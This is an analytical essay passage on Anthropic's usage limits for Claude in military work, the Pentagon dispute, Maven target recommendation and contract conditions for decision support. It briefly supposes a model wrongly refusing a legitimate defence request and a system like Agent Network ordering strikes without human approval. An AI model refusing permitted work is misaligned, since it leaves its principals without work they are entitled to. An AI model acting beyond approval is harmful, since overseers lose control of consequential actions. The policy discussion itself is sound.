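Democratic authority is a strong reason for the Pentagon to have the final say over its operations and to buy elsewhere if it dislikes a supplier's terms, but a much weaker reason to stop other companies from dealing with that supplier on work unrelated to defence. Anthropic's knowledge of Claude is a better reason for it to warn about reliability than to hold a permanent veto, because a later model may be reliable enough. The surveillance limit is based more on rights than on reliability, so better software would not remove the reason for it.

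### What such limits mean for decision support

Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare would not have prevented the Minab strike. Maven recommends targets and a person approves them, so using Claude to summarise intelligence or help prepare a target list did not obviously break the ban. The ban would apply if Agent Network, or a system like it, began to order strikes without approval.

The ban was also hard to enforce because it was purely contractual and Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude. A supplier can train a model to refuse certain requests, but the model may be unable to determine whether a request for a list of radar sites is for an exercise, a carefully reviewed plan or an attack without human approval. A mistaken refusal could delay a legitimate defence.

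One company's refusal matters little when others will sell. If four suppliers each had an independent 50% chance of refusing a use, the chance that all four would refuse is about 6%, and competition probably lowers it further. Outsiders also have trouble comparing the companies' terms. The Intercept had to sue to obtain military contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, according to *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026).

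Contracts could do more for decision support if they set conditions on how staff use the software. A supplier could require its customer to test staff with planted errors, keep the logs described above, show the age of every record and report serious failures to an independent office. Palantir could build in these requirements more easily than a language-model company, because its platform controls what reviewers see and when a target moves to the next stage. The military would still choose the targets. But a supplier that insisted on these conditions could lose the contract to one that did not, unless Congress or the Pentagon made them standard.
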